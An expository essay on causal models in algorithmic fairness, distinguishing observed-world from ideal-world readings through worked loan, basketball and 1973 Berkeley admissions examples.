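# Causal models in fairness analysis: whether the model describes the observed world or an ideal one

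## Causal models and two kinds of hypothetical world

Algorithmic fairness is the branch of machine learning research that studies whether predictions about people, and the decisions that banks, courts and employers base on them, depend wrongly on characteristics such as race or sex. Such a characteristic is called a *protected attribute*, written A. Many of the field's measures compare groups, for instance by the share of applicants in each who get a loan. Causal fairness analysis tries to explain such differences. It uses a model of what causes what to work out what would have happened to people under other circumstances.

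When a bank turns down someone's loan application, we can ask whether they would have got the loan if they had been of another race, or whether they would have got it in a society where race made no difference. These questions sound alike, and people mix them up in conversation. The first changes the person's race but keeps society as it is, including whatever makes life harder for one group than for another, while the second changes society and keeps the person's race the same.

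A causal model's equations may describe how the observed data came about (the *observed-world reading*) or how the same variables would relate in a world without discrimination (the *ideal-world reading*). The notation is the same either way, so an analyst can mistake one kind of model for the other and reach the wrong conclusion even if every calculation is correct.

### Equations, graphs and interventions

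Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, follow the computer scientist Judea Pearl in defining a *structural causal model* as three sets. The first contains background variables, which are unobserved and have no causes in the model, and the second contains the observed variables. The third contains an equation for each observed variable, which gives its value as a function of its direct causes and some of the background variables. Because the background values determine all the observed ones, Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, can use the background values to represent the individual people in the population.

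A small invented example will serve for the rest of this section. Let A be 1 for members of a disadvantaged group and 0 for everyone else. Let X be a person's savings, and let Y be a score for how reliably the person would repay a loan. The background variable U covers whatever else bears on savings, such as earnings and luck, and has the same distribution in both groups. The equations are:

X = U − 4A

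Y = 2X − 3A

Membership of the disadvantaged group lowers a person's savings by 4 units. It also lowers their score by 3 points compared with someone outside the group who has the same savings. The applicant has A = 1 and U = 10, so their savings are 6 and their score is 9. A neighbour with A = 0 and the same U = 10 has savings of 10 and a score of 20. The bank lends to people who score 15 or above, so it refuses the applicant and lends to the neighbour.

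Y here is the *outcome*, something that happens or that someone records in the world. The *prediction*, written Ŷ, is what an algorithm outputs about it. Suppose for simplicity that the bank predicts perfectly, so that Ŷ = Y. Perfect accuracy doesn't settle the matter of fairness. As Kusner and colleagues point out, if A affects the outcome, then a prediction that equals the outcome carries A's effect along with it. (In general the two need separate treatment, and *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2022) warns that a causal graph of the outcome may fail to describe the prediction.)

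The *causal graph* of a model is a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect. The savings model has three arrows, A → X, X → Y and A → Y. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) notes that a graph contains strictly less information than the equations because it omits the form of each dependence. For example, the same three arrows would fit a society in which members of group 1 saved 4 units more than other people. A graph's assumptions lie in its missing arrows because, as Plečko and Bareinboim note, a missing arrow rules out an influence, while an arrow only allows for one.

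To *intervene* on a variable is to replace its equation with a constant and leave the other equations unchanged. If a relative tops up the applicant's savings from 6 to 10, X = 10 replaces the equation for X, and the score becomes 2 × 10 − 3 = 17. That is enough for the loan, though the 3-point penalty still applies.

Intervening on a variable differs from observing it. Group membership affects both savings and scores, so people with high savings tend to come from group 0 and to avoid the penalty. An analyst who compared high savers with low savers in the bank's records would therefore overestimate the effect of a gift of money. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018) derives the same discrepancy algebraically for a linear model in which a third variable causes the other two.

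### How a counterfactual is computed

The question about the applicant's race concerns one person, about whom the bank already knows a good deal. *Structural counterfactuals* (Pearl, 2013) describes Pearl's three-step procedure for answering such questions.

1. *Abduction*: use the evidence about the person to update the probabilities of the background values. The applicant has A = 1 and X = 6, and since X = U − 4A, U must be 10.
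2. *Action*: replace the equation for the variable in question with the hypothetical value, here A = 0.
3. *Prediction*: solve the altered equations with the background values from the first step. Savings come to 10 and the score to 20.

The bank would have lent. In most real models, the evidence leaves U uncertain, so the third step yields a probability distribution over scores instead of a single number.

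Pearl says the second step "bends the course of history (minimally)", and the word "minimally" matters for fairness. His example is the sentence "Had Nixon pressed the button, a nuclear war would have started". This doesn't refer to a world in which Nixon presses the button but someone has disconnected the switch, because pressing a button requires no change to the wiring, even though that world would look more like actual history. Likewise, putting the applicant in group 0 requires no change to the 4-unit penalty on savings or the 3-point penalty on scores. Both penalties stay in force but no longer apply to the applicant.

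Counterfactuals about individuals also rest on assumptions that no experiment can check, as Loftus and colleagues stress. Suppose that in the savings model U is 8 or 12 with equal probability. A rival model keeps X = U for group 0 but has X = 16 − U for group 1. Under either model, half of group 0 saves 8 and half saves 12, while half of group 1 saves 4 and half saves 8, so even randomly assigning people to groups could not distinguish the models. But they disagree about a member of group 1 who has saved 8. Under the original model, this person's U is 12, and they would have saved 12 in group 0. Under the rival model, their U is 8, and they would still have saved 8. The average effect of group membership is a loss of 4 under both models, but the effect on this person depends on which model is correct.

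### Effects along chosen paths

In the savings example, moving a person with U = 10 from group 0 to group 1 lowers the score from 20 to 9, a total effect of −11. Part of this effect comes through the direct arrow and part through savings. Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, separates the two by using different values of A in different equations. Setting A = 1 in the score equation while keeping savings at 10, the value under A = 0, gives a score of 17, so the direct effect is −3. Setting A = 0 in the score equation while changing savings to 6, the value under A = 1, gives a score of 12, so the indirect effect is −8.

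A *path-specific effect* generalises this. The analyst chooses a set of arrows and lets the change in A travel only along those, while every other arrow carries the values it would have had without the change. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) applies the idea to a reoffending risk score, where the indirect effect is the effect of changing race only in the equation for a person's prior record.

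The two effects add up to −11 because the equations are linear, but a lending decision is not linear because it has a cut-off. Suppose the bank lowers its cut-off to 10. The applicant would score 17 with the direct effect alone and 12 with the indirect effect alone, and would get the loan in either case. With both effects, they score 9 and the bank refuses. Since neither effect alone leads to a refusal, there is no obvious value for the share of the refusal due to direct discrimination. Pearl proves that the total effect of a change always equals its direct effect minus the indirect effect of the reverse change. Here the direct effect on the decision is zero. The reverse indirect effect is one loan gained, because a member of group 1 with savings of 10 scores 17 and passes. The total effect is therefore one loan lost.

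The same paper distinguishes switching off a path from setting a variable, and much of the later argument depends on this distinction. Pearl's example is a drug that causes headaches. Its manufacturer wants to know whether the drug would still work if it were changed to remove this side effect. Setting "headache" to zero for every patient would be the wrong calculation, because people also get headaches for other reasons. The change would remove only the drug's effect on headaches and leave the other causes in place. Ending the effect of race on savings is the same kind of change. Savings would still vary, because people would still differ in U.

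### Changing the person or changing the mechanisms

The two questions about the loan can now be stated exactly, as two kinds of hypothetical. An *attribute change* gives a person a different protected attribute and leaves the world's causal mechanisms as they are. A *mechanism change* removes some causal effects of people's protected attributes but leaves the attributes themselves the same. In the savings model, removing an effect of A means replacing A with a fixed value in the relevant equation. If that value is 0, removing A's direct effect on the score gives Y = 2X, and also removing its effect on savings gives X = U.

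| Score with U = 10 | Applicant (A = 1) | Neighbour (A = 0) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The world as it is | 9 | 20 | 11 |
| Attribute change | 20 | 9 | 11, reversed |
| Direct effect removed | 12 | 20 | 8 |
| Both effects removed | 20 | 20 | 0 |

For the applicant, an attribute change and the removal of both effects give the same answer, 20. This is probably why the two are easy to confuse, since people usually ask the question on behalf of someone who has lost out. The results differ for the neighbour, who drops to 9 and loses the loan under an attribute change but stays at 20 under the mechanism change. An attribute change applied to everybody would swap the groups' positions and keep the gap at 11, whereas a mechanism change can eliminate the gap.

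In *What Is Fairness?*, Bothmann, Peters and Bischl (2022) propose judging decisions by a "fictitious, normatively desired" world, in which protected attributes have no effect on the outcome, either directly or through other variables. A person in that world still belongs to their original group, but the features that group membership affects in the real world take different values. They contrast this with Kusner and colleagues' *counterfactual fairness*, which requires a person's prediction to have the same distribution if their protected attribute were changed. That criterion compares two versions of a person under real-world mechanisms.

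A mechanism change can be made in more than one way. If 1 replaces A in both equations instead of 0, the applicant and the neighbour both score 9. Race makes no difference in that world either, and the bank refuses them both. So "a society where race made no difference" is an incomplete description unless it specifies the level at which the groups are made equal. Bothmann and colleagues take White people as the reference group when they apply their method. This seems the natural choice where the other group has suffered the harm, but the definition doesn't require it. They also concede that the change might alter the remaining relations. The 2 in Y = 2X comes from a society in which savings partly reflect discrimination, and savings might predict repayment differently in a society where they didn't.

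The common group measures of fairness need no causal model, but their results depend on which of these worlds supplies the data. *Demographic parity* requires predictions to have the same distribution in every group. *Equalized odds* requires this only among people with the same actual outcome. *Predictive parity*, which Loftus and colleagues call calibration, requires actual outcomes to have the same distribution in every group among people with the same prediction. In the world as it is, the bank's perfect predictions satisfy equalized odds and predictive parity but violate demographic parity by 11 points on average. If everyone's attribute is changed, the violation is just as large in the other direction. If both effects are removed, the predictions meet all three conditions.

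When predictions are imperfect, equalized odds and predictive parity cannot both hold except in special cases. According to Loftus and colleagues, one such case is when the outcome is statistically independent of the protected attribute. Removing both effects produces that independence here, since U has the same distribution in the two groups, but changing the attribute does not. Counterfactual fairness therefore does not necessarily produce fairness between groups, which *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) counts as a key difference between the two approaches.

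Similar terms refer to different hypothetical worlds. For Kusner and colleagues, the "counterfactual world" is one where the individual belongs to a different demographic group. Plečko and Bareinboim write of a "counterfactual reality" that results from changing a mechanism and would generate data without the biases of the past. Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich (2024), in *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse*, use counterfactuals in a third way. They doubt that intervening on someone's race always makes sense, and prefer to hold the attribute fixed and vary the initial conditions. They ask what would explain a different result for the person as they are. In the savings model, this shows a disparity without changing anyone's race, because a member of group 1 needs a U of 13 to reach the bar of 15, while a member of group 0 needs only 7.5. *The Use and Misuse of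 Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) sensibly requires analysts to settle first which counterfactual worlds they mean to consider, and what makes one of them close to the actual world.

### Which arrows are wrong

With the bar at 15, the applicant's score of 12 is still too low if the mechanism change removes only the direct effect, but the bank lends if the change removes both effects. The graph doesn't show which effects should be removed, because the arrow from A to X is the same whether the savings gap results from past discrimination, which a lender should perhaps disregard, or is a difference that a lender may fairly take into account.

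Plečko and Bareinboim define fairness criteria by the structure of the model. An outcome is fair with respect to direct effects if the protected attribute does not enter its equation, and fair with respect to indirect effects if no chain of arrows leads from the attribute to the outcome through other variables. These conditions are exact, and anyone with the full model can check them, but they establish only whether an influence exists, not whether it is objectionable. Plečko and Bareinboim also allow for the legal defence of business necessity, under which a firm may use a variable that its work requires even if that variable is associated with a protected attribute.

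Researchers differ on how to decide which causal paths from a protected attribute to an outcome are admissible. *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (2026) describes path-specific fairness as leaving that decision to institutions. Bothmann and colleagues would remove every effect of the attribute on the outcome, arguing that many current laws make no exception for particular paths, though they acknowledge that the law may change. Pearl, writing about disputes over hiring discrimination, treats the direct effect as the only one at issue.

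*Implementing Causal Perception* (2026) shows that a single arrow in a causal model can change the sign of a counterfactual gender gap. It compares two observers of the same decisions, one whose model includes a direct arrow from gender to the decision and one whose model lacks it. At one decision threshold, the gap was −0.150 under the first model and +0.037 under the second. Someone who objects to direct effects of gender may prefer the second model, but according to the paper, that preference is a normative judgment about the model, not a result of the measurement.

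Suppose an analyst receives the equations X = U − 4A and Y = 2X without being told whether they describe the observed world or an ideal one. If they describe the observed world, group membership lowers savings and affects repayment only through savings, and whether the savings gap is fair remains to be settled. If they describe an ideal world, someone has already considered that question and decided that the gap may stay. The applicant's fair score is then 12, and the real score of 9 is 3 points below it.

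Under the stricter ideal of X = U and Y = 2X, changing the attribute A has no effect, because A appears in neither equation. An auditor who confused the two kinds of hypothetical might use this model to ask whether applicants would have fared differently as members of another race. The answer would be "no" for every applicant, regardless of how the bank actually behaved.

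## A basketball example: three interpretations of one causal graph

The ambiguity in the savings equations arises just as easily in a graph without equations. *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning*, by Zeyu Tang, Jiji Zhang and Kun Zhang, gives an example with four facts about a basketball player: gender (A), height (B), position on court (C) and total points scored in the season (Y). Gender affects height, height determines position, and position determines points, so the graph is a single chain, A → B → C → Y.

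Tang, Zhang and Zhang list three ways to interpret this graph in a fairness analysis. An algorithm may have recovered it from the data. Someone may believe, from background knowledge, that the data came about this way. Or it may express how someone expects things to work in a world without discrimination. The same graph has different support in each case. The first two interpretations are versions of the observed-world reading, and the third is the ideal-world reading.

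### What supports each interpretation

*Causal discovery* algorithms infer a graph from patterns in data. If the chain is right, a player's gender gives no further information about their position once we know their height, and an algorithm can look for that pattern in the league's records. But three other graphs imply the same pattern. One is the reverse chain, in which points cause position, position causes height and height causes gender. We need prior knowledge about people to dismiss it, because the pattern in the records fits both chains equally well.

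Algorithms also disagree with one another on real data. In *Causal Humility*, Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) ran three common ones on the UCI Adult dataset, a standard set of records for predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. One algorithm drew a direct arrow from sex to income and several indirect paths through variables such as marital status and working hours. Another also drew the direct arrow from sex but found no path from race to income. The third, which leaves an arrow's direction open when the data don't determine it, found a fully directed path to income from marital status but none from race, sex or age.

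Someone who ran only the second algorithm could truthfully report that it found no path from race to income in these data, but could not conclude from this that race does not affect income. As Zanna and colleagues point out, the dataset has no variables for inherited wealth or discrimination by employers, so no algorithm could have drawn arrows from them.

Background knowledge can do better, since we know that men are taller on average and that coaches like tall players near the basket. *Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms* (2026), a study of heart failure data, uses a graph elicited from experts as the benchmark for discovery algorithms, which amounts to trusting the experts more than the algorithms. Experts can also be wrong. Kusner and colleagues call the untestable parts of a causal model "conjectures formulated according to the best of our knowledge" and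 expect analysts to revise them.

Still, these conjectures are about something, as *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges With Causal Fairness* (2022) makes explicit for counterfactual fairness. It assumes a true causal model of the world, defines fairness relative to that model, and treats any model the analyst fits as an approximation.

An ideal-world graph doesn't approximate anything in this sense, so its support has to come from an argument about how a league ought to treat its players. If someone thinks that height shouldn't decide where a player plays, records showing that it does are no objection. This suggests a partial check on a graph of unknown origin. If the graph has no path connecting height and position, but tall players cluster near the basket in the records, the graph is either a bad description or an ideal, and the analyst should find out which. The check fails when an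 ideal keeps all the arrows of the observed world, because it then fits the records as well as a description would.

Asking where the graph came from is a more reliable check. Zanna and colleagues propose a form, the Causal Card, that records this along with the assumptions behind a fairness claim. The analyst can report that experts specified the graph, that an algorithm learned it from data, that the evidence only partly identifies it, or that it came from several methods. None of these options naturally fits an ideal-world graph, so the form would need another.

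### Objecting to an arrow

As with the savings gap, a graph of the observed world doesn't show which of its arrows are objectionable. Tang, Zhang and Zhang compare two paths of the same shape, one from gender through height to basketball position and the other from nationality through favourite colour to reckless driving. The second may be objectionable even if the first is harmless.

Now suppose an analyst does object to the basketball path, perhaps because coaches put tall players under the basket out of habit and never find out who else could play there. She concludes that height shouldn't affect position, and wants to know how points would be distributed in a fair league. She can't work this out from the graph she has been using, because it still has an arrow from height to position. The graph represents either the actual league, which she objects to, or an ideal she doesn't share.

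The following example uses invented numbers. A is 0 for women and 1 for men, and there are equal numbers of each. Height is in centimetres, and higher values of C represent positions nearer the basket. The noise terms average zero and are independent of gender and of each other.

B = 170 + 12A + noise

C = 0.1(B − 170) + noise

Y = 300 + 40C

Women average 170 cm, a position of 0 and 300 points. Men average 182 cm, a position of 1.2 and 348 points. According to these equations, a woman would have scored 48 more points as a man. In the league the analyst has in mind, the difference would be zero.

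She can't get to that league just by deleting the arrow from height to position, because the position equation would still need a number in place of height.

| What goes into the position equation | Women's mean points | Men's mean points |
|---|---|---|
| The player's own height | 300 | 348 |
| 170 cm for everyone | 300 | 300 |
| 176 cm for everyone | 324 | 324 |
| 182 cm for everyone | 348 | 348 |
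| The height of a player drawn at random | 324 | 324 |

Every row below the first closes the gap between men and women, so we can't decide which of them to use by comparing the groups. The choice affects any decision based on the fair figures. For example, if the league pays a bonus at 320 points, a player with the average score would get it at the 176 cm and 182 cm levels, but not at 170 cm.

Setting a coefficient to zero still involves the choice but hides it, because the result depends on how the analyst writes the equation. The position equation can also be written C = 0.1B − 17 + noise. Removing the term with B from this form gives an average position of −17 and an average of −380 points, which is the average score in the model for players with zero height. Removing 0.1(B − 170) from the original form gives an average of 300 points, even though the two equations are equivalent.

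### Choosing what replaces the arrow

In *Procedural Fairness Through Decoupling Objectionable Data Generating Components*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2023) treat the replacement as a choice that needs a justification. They first fit the model to the data without any fairness constraint. Then they feed a fixed value, which they call a *reference point*, along each objectionable arrow and recompute everything downstream. Each arrow can have its own reference point, so a variable may pass on a reference point along one arrow and its real value along another. They choose the reference points that give the least advantaged people the best average predicted outcome. The idea comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who held that inequalities should work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged.

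This can produce surprising choices. In one of their experiments on the Adult data, the objectionable arrows ran from sex and from marital status to income. The procedure treated everyone as female along the first arrow and as married along the second. A simple attribute change would instead have treated women as men.

The rule seems less natural for a variable like height. If women are the least advantaged players and more points are better, the best value to use in the position equation is the greatest height the analyst allows. With a maximum of 210 cm, the average player would score 460 points, far above what either group scores now. That may be generous to players, but it is hard to believe that a fair league would have turned out this way. Rawls's principle concerns the distribution of benefits, so it need not answer the analyst's question, which was how points would be distributed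 in a world without a particular bias.

The last row of the table uses a different replacement. *Quantifying causal influences* (Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2012) measures the strength of an arrow by comparing the original distribution with the one that results from cutting the arrow and feeding the cut end with values drawn from the source variable's own distribution. In the league, each player's position would then depend on a randomly chosen player's height. Points across the league would have the same average and spread as today, but would be unrelated to a player's own height or gender. Janzing and colleagues prefer this method because it treats all values of the source variable alike and needs no reference level. Its drawback as a picture of a fair league is that it replaces a questionable way of assigning positions with a random one.

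The analyst might also find that she objected to the wrong thing. If she objects only to women being shorter, she could let position depend on how tall players are for their gender, as in C = 0.1(B − 170 − 12A) + noise. This removes gender's effect on position but keeps height's effect, so both groups average 300 points, and tall women and tall men still play near the basket.

Another approach is to refit the whole model with the unfair effect constrained to zero, but this may also change several effects that the analyst meant to leave alone. In a linear example, Tang, Wang and colleagues applied two constraints from earlier work, both aimed at the same unfair paths. Each also changed the coefficient on an arrow that nobody had objected to, and the size of the change varied from one solution to the next.

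### Is the graph about the outcome or the prediction?

So far Y has been the number of points players actually score. A fairness analysis is often about an algorithm's prediction Ŷ instead. Tang, Zhang and Zhang ask for a second check here, on whether the graph describes the variable whose fairness is in question.

In the outcome's graph, only position has an arrow into points. A typical regression takes gender, height and position as inputs and may give weight to any of them, so the prediction's graph has arrows from all three. Nothing in the algorithm makes it follow the order in which the variables cause one another.

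Suppose that the league records positions carelessly, with errors as variable as the noise in the position equation. The best linear forecast is then

Ŷ = 300 + 20C + 2(B − 170),

where C is the recorded position. The regression leans on height because height helps to correct the bad records. Average forecasts are right for both groups, at 300 and 348. But consider an auditor who thinks that position is a legitimate basis for a forecast and height is not. If he borrows the outcome's graph, every path from gender runs through position, and he finds nothing wrong. In fact, only 24 of the 48 points come through position. The other 24 go straight from height to the forecast.

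Some algorithms are an exception because they predict by following the causal model step by step, from gender to height to position to points. Their predictions can have the same graph as the outcome, although the builder usually needs the model's equations as well as its arrows.

### Four ways to audit a forecast

Tang, Zhang and Zhang imagine a practitioner who wants to check whether such a forecast is counterfactually fair, meaning it would stay the same if an attribute were changed. They go through four strategies.

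In Strategy 1, the practitioner draws the chain for the outcome and replaces Y with Ŷ, without knowing that the forecast comes from a regression. The graph describes how players score points, but the audit is supposed to examine how an algorithm predicts them. If he also carries over the outcome's equations, he will find a 48-point effect of gender whatever the algorithm does. For example, the forecast Ŷ = 300 + 40C − 48A, using true positions, is counterfactually fair because it subtracts exactly the points men gain from their height, but this audit would fail it.

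Strategy 2 is the same procedure, but this time the algorithm happens to follow the chain, so the graph is correct. The equations may still be wrong. Suppose the algorithm's position equation is flat up to 180 cm and rises only above that, while the practitioner assumes a steady rise of 0.1 per centimetre. For a woman of 165 cm who would be 177 cm as a man, his equations would raise the forecast by 48 points, but the algorithm would give the same forecast at both heights.

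The practitioner in Strategy 3 imagines a fair world in which height and position both affect points directly, then replaces points with the forecast Ŷ and runs the audit. This combines two mistakes. The graph describes an ideal world instead of the real one, and it describes how points are produced, whereas the forecast comes from a regression run in the real world. It is therefore hard to say what the audit's result measures.

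In Strategy 4, the practitioner learns that the forecast is a regression output and draws arrows to it from all three inputs. Tang, Zhang and Zhang see no technical mismatch here, but they object that people use causal definitions of fairness largely to learn how disparities arise in the world, and a graph of the algorithm's inputs doesn't show that.

This last complaint seems weaker than the others. A league that bases salaries on forecasts may want to know whether the forecasting system treats a player differently because of her gender, and Strategy 4 addresses that question directly. It would be a poor way to find out why women score fewer points, but it can be useful without answering that question.

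### Does the charge apply to counterfactual fairness?

Tang, Zhang and Zhang say that variants of Strategy 1 are common and cite the paper by Kusner and colleagues as one of four examples. This looks unfair as a criticism of that paper's definition. The definition needs a causal model of only the protected attribute and the person's other features, and the predictor is a separate function built on top of that model. Kusner and colleagues even criticise an example in a textbook that Pearl co-wrote because it "conflates the predictor Ŷ with the outcome Y".

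The calculation is straightforward when the observed-world equations are kept separate from the forecasting formula. The auditor takes a woman, uses the equations to work out what her height and recorded position would be if she were a man, and puts the new values into the formula. Her forecast rises by 48 points under the formula with the careless records and doesn't change under the formula that subtracts 48 for men. The auditor doesn't have to guess the prediction's graph, because the formula shows what the prediction depends on.

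The charge does apply to auditors who can't see the formula. In the first three strategies, the practitioner doesn't know how the algorithm computes its forecasts, so he uses a graph of something else instead. If he could run the algorithm on altered inputs, that would fix the first two strategies, because he could see what it does with the new height and position. Strategy 3 would still fail, because the altered inputs would still come from an imaginary world.

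### Definitions for the data and a flowchart for the rest

Tang, Zhang and Zhang conclude that causal definitions are best suited to auditing data. They rewrite four of them accordingly: no direct discrimination, no indirect discrimination, counterfactual fairness and a path-specific version of it. In each, they replace Ŷ with Y and add that the graph or model must describe how data arise in the current reality. Rewritten counterfactual fairness requires that, for all values of the variables,

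P(Y_{A←a}(U) = y | A = a, X = x) = P(Y_{A←a′}(U) = y | A = a, X = x).

X stands for the person's other observed features. The left side keeps the person's attribute as it is, and the right side changes it to a′.

The added condition about current reality rules out the ideal-world reading. Without this condition, an analyst could delete the arrow from height to position, test the resulting model and conclude that the league's data are fair.

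The rewritten definitions give different results for the basketball data. There is no direct discrimination, since no arrow runs from gender to points. Counterfactual fairness fails by 48 points, even if there is nothing unfair about height's role in basketball, which Tang, Zhang and Zhang think may be the case. Whether there is indirect discrimination depends on whether the analyst considers the influence of height or position unjustified. The definitions that let the analyst pick out paths are more useful for finding discrimination, as opposed to any effect of gender, but they leave her with the hard judgment of which influences are unjustified.

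The data audit is the first stage of a flowchart. Its second stage concerns the prediction and its third the later impact of using it, after which newly collected data can go through the whole process again. The running example is a music school. An audit of the data asks whether past admissions committees discriminated. The prediction stage takes the past decisions to be sound and asks whether this year's committee evaluates applicants without bias. The impact stage looks at what becomes of the applicants who didn't get in, and whether their ethnic groups lose ground among violinists. The school can't fix that alone, so this stage brings in outside help such as public investment in education. (Tang, Zhang and Zhang would like to see more work *with* the data-generating process over time, steering it through decisions, because an institution can rarely delete a social mechanism by decree.)

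For the prediction stage, they recommend measures that need no causal model, such as demographic parity and equalized odds, arguing that most algorithms ignore causal structure anyway. But causal measures need not be limited to the data. Plečko and Bareinboim separate bias detection, fair prediction and fair decision-making, and use causal tools for all three.

Rudoler, Asemota and Hooker (2025), in *Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness*, accept the distinction between data and predictions but audit the data without a causal model. For a yes-or-no outcome, they estimate the chance of a good result given a person's features, average it within each group, and take the difference between groups. This avoids causal assumptions and gives them confidence intervals. The same calculation with points as the outcome would find the 48-point gap in the basketball data. It wouldn't show that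 the gap comes through height, so it can't help an analyst decide which arrow, if any, to object to.

### What if the data are not clean?

The advice about predictions assumes that the data are "clean", by which Tang, Zhang and Zhang mean that the process behind the data satisfies whichever fairness definition the practitioner has chosen. They warn against taking this assumption for granted. They also argue that trying to make predictions both fair and accurate is justified only if the data contain no discrimination, because otherwise accurate predictions are those that closely match a discriminatory record.

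The data that people worry about most are the least likely to pass. Kusner and colleagues describe a city that predicts crime from arrest records. Some neighbourhoods have more arrests because they have more police, and race affects where people live because housing is segregated. A resident with no arrest may have committed a crime without being caught. Requiring the algorithm to be equally accurate across races for people with the same arrest status would not fix this problem.

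Suppose the analyst rejects height's effect on position and chooses the 176 cm level, so that the fair average is 324 points for everyone. An algorithm that perfectly predicts recorded points satisfies equalized odds and predictive parity, as the bank's perfect predictions did, but its predictions average 24 points below the fair figure for women and 24 above it for men. The algorithm does violate demographic parity, but it would violate it by the same amount if height's effect were harmless.

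The non-causal measures can be computed on unclean data, but they show less than people may think. Passing equalized odds doesn't show that the records are worth matching. *A Review of Fairness and A Practical Guide to Selecting Context-Appropriate Fairness* (2024) acknowledges this limitation in its own chart for selecting such measures, and suggests adding a causal measure for the data.

It also seems odd to reserve causal tools for the data audit. Kusner and colleagues designed counterfactual fairness for predictors because the recorded outcome may carry historical bias. Their method predicts from factors that the protected attribute doesn't influence, so it doesn't require clean data. Tang, Zhang and Zhang could point out that it still trains the predictor to match the biased record as closely as possible, which limits what the method can achieve. But a practitioner who has to make predictions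 from biased records is surely better off with a tool designed for such records than with one that assumes they are unbiased.

Tang, Zhang and Zhang say that people can start one stage of the flowchart before finishing the previous one, and they admit that detecting discrimination in data doesn't easily lead to a way of correcting it. They hope that repeated rounds of decisions, outside help and new data will gradually produce a fairer process, but a league that has to set salaries this year can't wait for that. It can keep using the recorded points or replace them with estimates of what players would have scored in a fair league. If it uses estimates, someone has to choose between 300, 324 and 348.

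## Berkeley admissions in 1973: explaining a recorded disparity

An analyst who asks whether past decisions were discriminatory has to find out what produced them, and so needs a model of the observed world, including the parts they dislike. By contrast, a league that wants to pay players what they would have earned in a fair world has to decide what that world is like.

In the fall of 1973, 12,763 people applied to 101 graduate departments at the University of California, Berkeley, according to *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues, 2025). The university admitted about 44.2% of the 8,442 men and 34.6% of the 4,321 women. In 1975, Peter Bickel, Eugene Hammel and William O'Connell reported that the gap disappeared when they compared men and women who had applied to the same department. Women had tended to apply to departments that were hard to get into. The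 researchers saw no sign that the people deciding on admissions had discriminated against women.

### The gap by department

Most later discussions use the six largest departments, numbered 1 to 6 here. The figures come from DePaul University's *Gender Bias in Berkeley Grad School Admissions*, apart from the bottom row, which follows from the others. (DePaul has 835 men in department 1, but the published totals imply 825.)

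| Department | Men applying | Men admitted | Women applying | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 825 | 62% | 108 | 82% |
| 2 | 560 | 63% | 25 | 68% |
| 3 | 325 | 37% | 593 | 34% |
| 4 | 417 | 33% | 375 | 35% |
| 5 | 191 | 28% | 393 | 24% |
| 6 | 373 | 6% | 341 | 7% |
| All six | 2,691 | 44.5% | 1,835 | 30.3% |

The overall gap in the six departments is 14 points, compared with just under 10 points across the whole university. Yet women had higher admission rates than men in four of the six departments, and men led by only 3 and 4 points in the other two. About half of the men but only 7% of the women applied to departments 1 and 2, which admitted most of their applicants. Statisticians call this reversal *Simpson's paradox*.

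One way to adjust for the difference in applications is to calculate admission rates as if men and women had applied to the same mix of departments. The University of Pennsylvania's *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?* weights each department by its total number of applicants and gets average admission rates of 39% for men and 43% for women.

### Direct and indirect parts

The usual causal graph has three variables: sex (A), department (D) and the admission decision (Y). Sex affects which department people apply to, and departments differ in the share of applicants they admit, so the graph includes the path A → D → Y. A direct arrow, A → Y, represents any difference in how committees treated men and women.

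Plečko and Bareinboim turn this graph into equations for a simplified university with only two departments, arts and sciences. Let A be 1 for men and 0 for women, and let D be 1 for sciences and 0 for arts. Then

chance of applying to sciences = 0.5 + λA

chance of admission = 0.1 + αA + βD.

Here λ is the effect of sex on department choice, β is the advantage of applying to sciences, and α is the direct effect of sex on admission. A woman's overall chance of admission is 0.1 + 0.5β, and a man's is 0.1 + α + (0.5 + λ)β. The gap is therefore α + λβ, where α is the direct part and λβ is the indirect part. Plečko and Bareinboim set α = 0, λ = 0.2 and β = 0.7, so the gap is 14 percentage points, all of it indirect.

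These values reproduce the gap but not the real admission rates, since they have 59% of men and 45% of women getting in. For a similar calculation with the real departments, suppose each woman had applied where she did but had been admitted at that department's rate for men. Department 1 would have admitted 62% of its 108 women, department 2 would have admitted 63% of its 25, and so on. Altogether, about 556 women would have got in, compared with the 557 who really did. So the direct effect is almost zero, and the whole 14-point gap comes from where people applied.

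However, this zero is an average. If each department had admitted women at the rate it admitted men, women would have lost about 34 places in departments 1, 2, 4 and 6 and gained about 34 in departments 3 and 5. Plečko and Bareinboim give a hypothetical hiring example in which a firm favours men among younger applicants and women among older ones, and the average direct effect is zero. The result also depends on whose applications we hold fixed. If men had applied to the same departments but been admitted at women's rates, about 51.5% of them would have got in instead of 44.5%, mostly because so many had applied to department 1. For these men, the direct effect of being male was a loss of about 7 percentage points.

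Plečko and Bareinboim also imagine a lawsuit in which the plaintiffs' experts present a rival model, with α = 0.14 and β = 0. It produces the same 14-point gap, but all of it is direct discrimination. Since both models fit the overall gap, the department figures are needed to show which is right. With β = 0, every department would be equally hard to get into, but men's admission rates ranged from 6% to 63% across departments.

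### Is the path through department acceptable?

This decomposition shows how the gap arose, but someone still has to decide whether the indirect part is discrimination. Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, use Berkeley to introduce the *resolving variable*, a variable that the protected attribute influences "in a manner that we accept as non-discriminatory". A decision shows *unresolved discrimination* if some path of arrows leads from the protected attribute to the decision without passing through a resolving variable.

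If we call department choice a resolving variable, only the direct arrow from sex to admission can be discriminatory; otherwise, the 14 points that pass through department choice count as well. The graph and the numbers are the same in both cases. Kilbertus's thesis, *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021), describes such labels as "deliberate judgment calls" about a model of the observed data.

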